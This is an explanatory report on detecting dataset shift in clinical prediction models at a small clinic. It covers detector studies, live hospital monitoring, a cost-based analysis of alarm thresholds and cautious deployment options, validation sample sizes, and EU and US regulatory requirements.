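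The detector found shifts between age groups, in patients admitted from nursing homes, and when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones. It found no shift when a model moved from academic hospitals to community ones, which is closer to a move from a large hospital to a clinic. It also found no shift between men and women, or when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. It did find one when a hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. It found no shift between the whole pandemic period and earlier years, but with a 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

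Performance generally fell somewhat when a shift was detected, but not for all patients. For patients over 65, the move from community to academic hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.05. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but a measure more sensitive to false alarms fell by 0.26. After the changes in blood testing, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

In the retraining experiment, Subasri and colleagues replayed records from March 2019 to August 2020 as if the model were in use. They got the best results by testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time at a 1% significance level and retraining the model on the previous 60 days of data. Retraining after alarms worked better than retraining at fixed intervals.

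The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 over leaving the model unchanged is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, close to chance, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in most of the diagnostic groups reported. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same months on which they measured the gain. Some benefit is plausible, but the reported size is not a sound basis for planning.

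A small clinic could not use the method. It would need 20 months to see 1,000 patients, and 60 days of data would give it about 100 patients and four complications to learn from.

Pooling data from several sites would fill a sample faster, but it can hide a shift at one of them. If the clinic's 50 patients are pooled with 950 from unchanged hospitals, a rise in the clinic's share of patients over 65 from 40% to 60% moves the pooled share by only one percentage point. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared a separate monitor at each site with a single central monitor, in a simulation with real breast cancer images. The separate monitors improved the F1 score for detecting shifts by 1.4% to 10.3%.

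### What live monitors have caught

The clearest example of an alarm in a live system comes from Clalit, an Israeli health provider. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes Clalit's model, which predicts hospital admissions from 48 features. Clalit uses the predictions to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, its monitor flagged a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, a blood measurement. Staff traced the shift to a new test kit that laboratories had begun using in March.

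The shift grew slowly, probably because the model uses each patient's latest result, and patients kept their old values until their next test. In a simulation, after 18 months the new kit changed the estimated risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The alarm was correct and its cause was worth knowing, but the shift would have changed the care of few patients.

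Noori and colleagues also report a more harmful change, which they found by logging nearly three million predictions and their outcomes. A model in New York that predicted whether patients would keep their appointments did worse during severe weather. A snowstorm can change who turns up without changing anything in the patients' records, so a monitor that used only those records might have missed the change.

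*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly checks include Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared tests on patient characteristics and scanner settings, but the problems the paper describes were mostly technical. Two algorithms stopped running, one because staff had renamed a type of scan and the other because of a change in the computer systems. A third often crashed on images from a new kind of CT scanner. The annual review traced the crashes to very large images and thin slices, and the team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm.

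Small samples are a problem even there. Three of the 17 algorithms run only three or four times a week, less often than the clinic's model would. A week without any runs is an unmistakable sign of trouble for an algorithm that normally runs 32 times a week, but it would happen by chance about once in 20 weeks for one that averages three.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar programme at Stanford Health Care that specifies who must act when a measure changes. It lists effort and cost among the main obstacles for health systems with limited resources.

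Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitor that a hospital could buy instead of building its own. They ran old chest X-rays through two commercial products at two British hospital groups. At the first site, the monitor flagged 78 of 898 images as outliers, and about 90% of those had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. However, the rule set the cut-off near the 90th percentile of the scores for the same 898 images, so it would flag almost a tenth of any collection, whether or not the data had shifted.

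The monitor also signalled four changes in how often the products reported particular findings. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts, so some or all of the four may be false alarms. The results for the second site are missing because the system deleted its raw data after 30 days. A clinic with that setting would never have raw data from more than about 50 patients to examine after an alarm.

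### Did alarms mean worse predictions?

The table compares the main studies. "Replayed" means that researchers ran old records through a monitor as if they were arriving live.

| Study | Type of shift | Cases compared at a time | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kore and colleagues | Natural and simulated | 500 to 4,000 images | Average AUROC mostly stable |
| Koch and colleagues | Simulated | 10 to 500 images | Better or worse, depending on the group and measure |
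| Fernández-Narro and colleagues | Natural | About 20,000 admissions | Worse across the coding change |
| Subasri and colleagues | Natural, replayed | 1,000 hospital stays for retraining | Worse overall, mixed across groups |
| Noori and colleagues, Clalit | Natural, live | Not reported | Very small changes in risk |
| Cook and colleagues | Natural, live | 3 to about 8,000 runs a week | Missing results; no figures for accuracy |
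| Luis and colleagues | Natural, replayed | 898 images | Not measured |

In these studies, an alarm is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of harm, which agrees with Badea and colleagues' experiments on altered X-rays. The link between alarms and harm might look stronger if more studies reported results for individual diseases and patient groups, since averages hid losses in several studies.

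Koch and colleagues tested detectors on 10 to 50 cases, but most of their shifts replaced the entire population with one subgroup. A clinic is more likely to see a partial change. When they only increased the share of low-quality images, detection power fell, though less for the classifier test than for the other two detectors. D3M's test on hospital records used 200 patients, and Detectron's good results with 10 to 50 cases came from shifts that sharply reduced the model's performance.

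### How far benchmark results carry over

As on benchmark data, large changes that affect every case are generally easy to detect in hospital data, while changes in the mix of familiar cases are hard. Several studies found this for changes in the ratio of male to female patients. Detectors missed these changes or needed thousands of images to detect them in retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and Subasri and colleagues detected no shift in hospital records either.

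The ranking of detectors carries over less well. Classifier tests were weak in Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark but the best of three on retinal photographs. Koch and colleagues suggest this is because researchers know more about training ordinary classifiers than about training kernels. The 1,000 training images from the new population must also have helped. A clinic without such images has no reason to expect the same ranking. It should also treat published sample sizes as optimistic when they come from shifts that affect every case.

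Benchmarks also leave out many of the faults that live monitors detect, such as renamed scans, new test kits and missing results. A small clinic can detect some of these faults because they affect one known quantity. For example, if a new kit raises every result for one blood value by half a standard deviation, a two-sided test on that value alone detects the change 94% of the time with 50 patients and a well-measured reference. If the clinic tests 48 features, as many as Clalit's model uses, and applies a Bonferroni correction, it detects the change only about 60% of the time.

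## Should a model be used before shift can be reliably detected?

Whether to use a model before shift can be reliably detected depends mainly on how much harm it would do if the data have shifted, compared with how much good it would do if they haven't. A weak test changes the decision only when the possible harm is moderate. Watching outcomes and being able to withdraw the model quickly can matter more than the first test.

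If the clinic in the example waits to use a good model, some patients will have complications that closer follow-up could have prevented. If it uses a bad model right away, doctors may worry too little about patients who are in danger, and with 50 patients a month it could take a long time for anyone to notice.

### What a weak test changes

Suppose the probability of a harmful shift at the clinic is 30% before testing. The clinic runs a test with 45% power and a 5% false alarm rate, which is what Detectron's entropy version achieved with ten heart patients. Among 1,000 such clinics, 300 have a harmful shift. The test raises an alarm at 135 of these and at 35 of the other 700, so 79% of its alarms are correct. It raises no alarm at the remaining 830 clinics, but 165 of them have a harmful shift, so the lack of an alarm lowers the probability only from 30% to 20%.

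Now suppose that, compared with the clinic's usual care, an unshifted model gains one unit of benefit per patient and a shifted one loses L units. After a test without an alarm, using the model is better on average than usual care if 0.8 is more than 0.2 × L, so L must be below about 4. Without a test, L would have to be below 2.3, and after an alarm, below 0.26. The test therefore affects the decision only if L is between 0.26 and 4. If L is 10, the clinic should not use the model, whatever the test result.

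Whether to use the model depends at least as much on the starting probability of shift as on the test. If that probability is 10%, using the model after no alarm is worthwhile for any L up to about 15, but at 50% the limit falls to 1.7.

The 45% power is also optimistic for the clinic, because it comes from a shift that sharply reduced the model's performance and was visible in the inputs. If a third of harmful shifts leave the inputs unchanged, as the clinic's early treatment would, the test detects those shifts only 5% of the time. Its average power falls to 32%, the probability of a harmful shift after no alarm rises to 24%, and the limit on L falls to 3.2.

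### Letting costs set the alarm threshold

The customary 5% significance level takes no account of what a missed shift costs. Let π be the starting probability of a harmful shift, α the false alarm rate and β the power. If the clinic uses the model only when there is no alarm, its average gain per patient is

(1 − π)(1 − α) − πL(1 − β).

A lower threshold catches more harmful shifts but also withholds more good models. The best rule is to raise the alarm when the data are more than (1 − π) / (πL) times as probable with a harmful shift as without one. If π is 30% and L is 3, this ratio is 0.78, so the clinic should hold the model back even when the evidence slightly favours no harmful shift.

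The table applies this rule to a test with a normally distributed statistic and 45% power at the 5% level. A gain of zero means the clinic is better off refusing the model.

| Loss from a shifted model, L | Gain with no test | Gain at a 5% false alarm rate | Best false alarm rate | Power at that rate | Gain at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 9% | 58% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 28% | 82% | 0.35 |
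| 10 | 0 | 0 | 58% | 96% | 0.17 |

For this test, 5% is the best false alarm rate only if L is about 0.6, meaning that a harmful shift does less harm than a working model does good. When L is 3, raising the rate from 5% to 28% doubles the average gain. When L is 10, the model is worth using only if the test result is clearly reassuring, so the clinic would turn down most good models.

These rates would be intolerable for an alarm that went off every month, but they are more reasonable for a single decision about whether to start using the model, especially if an alarm leads to a period of caution rather than permanent refusal.

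### Options between use and refusal

The clinic can limit the harm from a bad model while it collects evidence. The table shows what the clinic gives up with each option and what the option yields in a month, assuming 4% of patients have a complication. The clinic may still have to wait up to six months to learn whether a patient has had one.

| Option | Main cost | Monthly yield |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model's benefit to all 50 patients | 50 predictions and about two complications, unaffected by the model |
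| Abstention on unfamiliar cases | The benefit to patients the model declines | 50 sets of inputs, but unaffected outcomes only for declined patients |
| Human review of every case | More than eight hours of staff time, at ten minutes per patient | 50 expert opinions, available immediately |
| Staged release, starting with 10 patients in 50 | The benefit to 40 patients | 50 predictions, with unaffected outcomes for 40 patients |
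| Pooling with nine similar clinics | Data-sharing agreements, and less attention to any one site | 500 predictions and about 20 complications |

**Silent running** gives the cleanest evidence because doctors don't see the model's warnings. Once doctors act on warnings, they may prevent some of the predicted complications, which makes correct warnings look like false alarms. *From bedside to bench*, a review of predictive AI in medicine, notes more generally that validation after deployment brings its own challenges. The clinic's expected loss from silent running depends on L. After a test without an alarm, it is 30 units a month if L is 1 and 10 if L is 3. If L is above 4, the clinic loses nothing on average, because it shouldn't be using the model yet anyway.

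**Abstention** works if the harm is concentrated in patients a detector can recognise. Suppose that after a harmful shift, a quarter of the clinic's patients are unlike the hospital's. The model loses 15 units on each of them and gains 1 on each of the others, so the average loss, L, is 3 units. A detector that catches 80% of the unfamiliar patients and wrongly sets aside 5% of the others cuts the average loss to about 0.04. A detector no better than chance, which sets aside 5% of both groups, cuts it only to about 2.9. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results on intensive-care records show that both cases are realistic.

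**Human review** is only as good as the reviewers' ability to notice errors. If they prevent half the harm from a shifted model, using it after no alarm is worthwhile for L up to about 8, before counting their time. If they prevent a tenth, the limit rises only to 4.5. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a warning on this point from Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a health care safety nonprofit. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray, but the clinician may only glance at it, so the hospital also needs to measure how often reviewers catch serious errors. The clinic could test its reviewers by including ten records with known errors, but such a small sample would again leave much uncertainty. If the reviewers found eight, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from 44% to 97%.

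**Staged release** limits the number of patients exposed to the model, which can run silently for the rest. If the clinic chooses the exposed patients at random, it can also compare the two groups' outcomes. But the clinic is too small to measure a realistic benefit on its own. Detecting a fall in complications from 4% to 3% with 80% power requires about 5,300 patients in each group, and the clinic would need more than 17 years to see that many, even with equal groups.

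**Pooling** is the only option that yields more cases. It can hide a shift at one site, but it gives the clinic a basis for its starting probability. If the model had failed at three of ten comparable clinics, the estimated probability of failure would be 30%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%. If it had worked at all 20 of 20 comparable clinics, the upper limit would be 14% (by the exact version of the rule of three), and using the model after no alarm would be worthwhile for L up to about 11. Schabacker advises buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those settings are comparable. The settings have to be similar in staffing and ways of working as well as in patients.

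These options work well together. The clinic could run the model silently for a few months, then release it in stages, with the option to abstain. Somebody also needs the authority to stop it. Health Data Management lists three decisions to assign in advance: overriding the model for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart.

### What the clinic can check before the first patient

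The clinic can begin without waiting for new patients. If it was open before it received the model, its old records may contain the evidence it needs. Five years at 50 patients a month would give 3,000 patients and about 120 complications, all with known outcomes. If the records contain the inputs the model uses and the clinic's practices haven't changed much since, they are as good as several years of silent running and place no burden on patients.

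Staff can also look for differences that can be found without statistics. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, call this preemptive maintenance and distinguish it from designing stable models, monitoring data and responding to users' complaints. Preemptive maintenance includes matching old data fields and codes to new ones, and adjusting a model's probabilities to a new site before wider use. They caution that some shifts can't be foreseen, and that others can't be corrected until the new site has collected enough data.

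The hospital, for its part, can estimate how many future patients will be of a kind it has rarely seen. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sort cases into categories, such as diagnoses, and define the *blind-spot mass* as

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over categories x with N(x) < τ.

Here P(x) is the probability that a future case falls in category x, N(x) is the number of training records in that category, and τ is the number of records considered enough. If τ is 1, B is the probability that the next patient belongs to a category with no training records.

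The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next record belongs to a category absent from the data. Suppose 20 hospital records contain eight patients with diagnosis A, five with B, three with C, and one each with D, E, F and G. If we remove each patient in turn, four of the 20 have a diagnosis that none of the other 19 has. The estimated probability that the next patient has a new diagnosis is 4/20, or 20%. The general formula is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once and n is the number of records.

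Suppose 500 combinations of age group and diagnosis appear only once in the hospital's 50,000 records. About 1% of new patients from the same population would then have a combination that isn't in those records. At 50 patients a month, that is about one patient every two months.

By the same reasoning, the estimate of B(τ) for higher thresholds is the share of records in categories with at most τ records. In the small example, the estimate of B(3) is 7/20, or 35%. For their reported results, Pal and colleagues instead used observed frequencies, counting only categories with fewer than τ records. This method gives 20% for B(3) and always gives zero for B(1), because a category without records has an observed frequency of zero. It therefore leaves out the unseen cases that the Good–Turing estimate was designed to capture.

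They applied the method to 275 hospital admissions from a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, using the first four digits of each patient's main diagnosis code as the category. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95%. They got the same figure for data from wearable motion sensors and take this as a sign that the problem is general. The match is weak evidence, because the figure depends heavily on the number of records and how finely the analyst categorizes them. In another set of sensor data, dividing 14 activities into 78 narrower states raised the blind-spot mass.

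Having few records in a category doesn't mean that the model fails there, either. A patient with a rare diagnosis may have ordinary laboratory values that the model handles well. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered categories + B × accuracy in the others.

If B is 35% and accuracy is 90% on common categories and 60% on rare ones, overall accuracy is 79.5%. The equation always holds, but it can bound overall accuracy only if something is known about accuracy on the rare categories. They suggest calculating B before relying on abstention, since a rule calibrated on the hospital's data can meet its target on average while its errors cluster in rare categories.

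The more serious limitation for the clinic is that B describes the hospital's patients. If rare diagnoses are more common at the clinic, the hospital's figure will be too low. The clinic could correct this using only a list of its past diagnoses. If 30 of its last 600 patients had diagnoses with fewer than five hospital records, its blind-spot mass would be about 5%.

### How many cases a local validation needs

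Testing a finished model on data from elsewhere is called *external validation*, and the usual advice is to use far more cases than a small clinic has. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) drew repeated samples from a large dataset to test how stable the results were. It recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. At two complications a month, the clinic would need 50 months to see 100 and more than eight years to see 200.

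Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object that such rules ignore the model and the setting. They instead calculate the sample size from the precision needed. In one example, a model predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of them do. Estimating the model's AUROC to within 0.05 takes 347 patients. Checking whether its predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate takes 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate. If the patients' risks vary less than assumed, more patients are needed.

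To show the effect of too small a sample, they also simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated version of this model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk varied between studies from about 0% to 30%. For a predicted risk of 90%, it varied from about 60% to 100%. A clinic that ran one study this small could easily reject a good model or trust a bad one.

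Rare outcomes make this harder. If the clinic's true AUROC is 0.8 and 4% of patients have a complication, the clinic needs about 1,960 patients for the same precision, which would take more than three years to collect. After the first month, the 95% margin would be roughly ±0.3, so the clinic could hardly distinguish a good model from random guessing.

The clinic can run a cruder check much sooner by comparing the number of complications with the number the model predicted. After one month, chance alone can make the ratio of these numbers wrong by a factor of about four. After a year, with 600 patients and 24 complications, the factor is about 1.5, which is small enough to notice predicted risks that are more than twice too high, as in the earlier blood-marker example. The last of that year's outcomes, though, arrive six months later. Riley and colleagues note that early pilot data can count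 towards the final sample, so the clinic loses nothing by starting with a rough check.

The results of even a large validation study eventually go out of date. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so a model's performance will too. They want researchers to spend less effort on new models and more on validating promising ones repeatedly. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, however, contends that immediate external validation may be unnecessary if the development data are large and represent the target population. It also warns that requiring validation can encourage meaningless studies that are too small.

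The hospital's dataset is large, but nobody knows whether it represents the clinic, so it's unclear whether this exception applies. The warning about small studies is more relevant, because requiring every clinic to validate a model before use would produce many studies of 50 or 100 patients, with results that vary mostly by chance. Repeated validation makes more sense if the clinic adds new results to a running total and combines them with data from similar sites.

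### What US and EU rules require

The EU AI Act puts the main duty to monitor on the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, even for free. In the example, that would probably be the hospital. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data "may be provided by deployers", such as the clinic. Article 72 sets no minimum number of cases and doesn't require evidence from each site.

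It is not entirely clear when this duty starts for medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that these products include medical devices. But the postponement doesn't cover the chapter on monitoring, and Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, interprets the law as applying that duty to device makers from 2 August 2026.

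If that reading is right, providers must already monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, isn't due until September 2027. Models released before the main requirements take effect are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. Europe's older duty to monitor medical devices after sale still applies.

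The Omnibus helps small companies more than small sites. Small providers get simpler documentation and quality requirements, but these don't increase the number of patients at a clinic. A more useful provision lets providers test high-risk medical AI in real conditions before release, in partnership with sites that may use it. A hospital could use this provision to run a trial at several clinics.

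The United States is still deciding what to require. Under general device rules, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to a report. In August 2026, the FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices, asked for views on monitoring generative AI devices after release. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

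Some of this could eventually help small sites. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had given it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In November, Schabacker said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the system, but he named no participants and gave no timetable. If small clinics are included, they could compare their results with those of similar sites.

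RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. These models would be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. A framework limited to in-house use would not cover the move of the clinic's model out of the large hospital where it began.

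### Local evidence first, or the harm of delay

Those who would require local evidence before a model is used can point to models that failed when moved to a new setting. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* gives the example of a model trained on city patients that misjudges risk in rural areas, and adds that such misuse is more likely where resources are scarce. The patients most exposed to a shift are therefore often at the sites least able to detect it. Davis and colleagues warn that users also lose trust in a model once they notice it is inaccurate, and that regaining that trust takes systematic effort.

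A clinic that introduces a harmful model has caused the harm, which some people consider ethically worse than allowing equally serious injuries by continuing usual care. They will therefore give L a high value. Patients have also usually not agreed to bear the risk so that others can benefit.

Business groups stress the harm of waiting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, so it has an interest in faster approval, but that doesn't make its warning wrong. Small hospitals may have the most to gain from a good model if they have few specialists. Davis and colleagues call for monitoring advice adapted to local resources so that patients at small community hospitals can benefit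 from AI too.

The case for early use depends heavily on monitoring. Suppose the clinic could either use the model immediately or wait for 100 complications and their outcomes, which would take 56 months and 2,800 patients. If it used the model throughout that time without checking it, the expected gain would be 0.7 × 2,800, or 1,960 units, and the expected loss would be 0.3 × 2,800 × L. Early use would be worthwhile only if L were below 2.3, as before.

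Now suppose that monitoring detects a harmful shift after a year and the clinic stops using the model. Only 600 patients are exposed, so the expected loss is 180 × L, and early use is worthwhile for L up to about 11. Being able to stop after a year raises the tolerable harm from 2.3 to about 11, while the weak test on the first ten patients raised it to 4. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that someone acts on the monitoring results.

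The clinic can also lower L by changing how doctors use the model. If they use it only to add patients to the close follow-up list, a bad model mostly wastes appointments, and L may be below 1. If they also use it to take patients off the list, a bad model can lead to missed complications, and L may be 10 or more. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when doctors use the model to withhold care. A clinic could reasonably start by using the model only to add patients, and keep its low-risk predictions hidden until the clinic has a year or more of outcomes.
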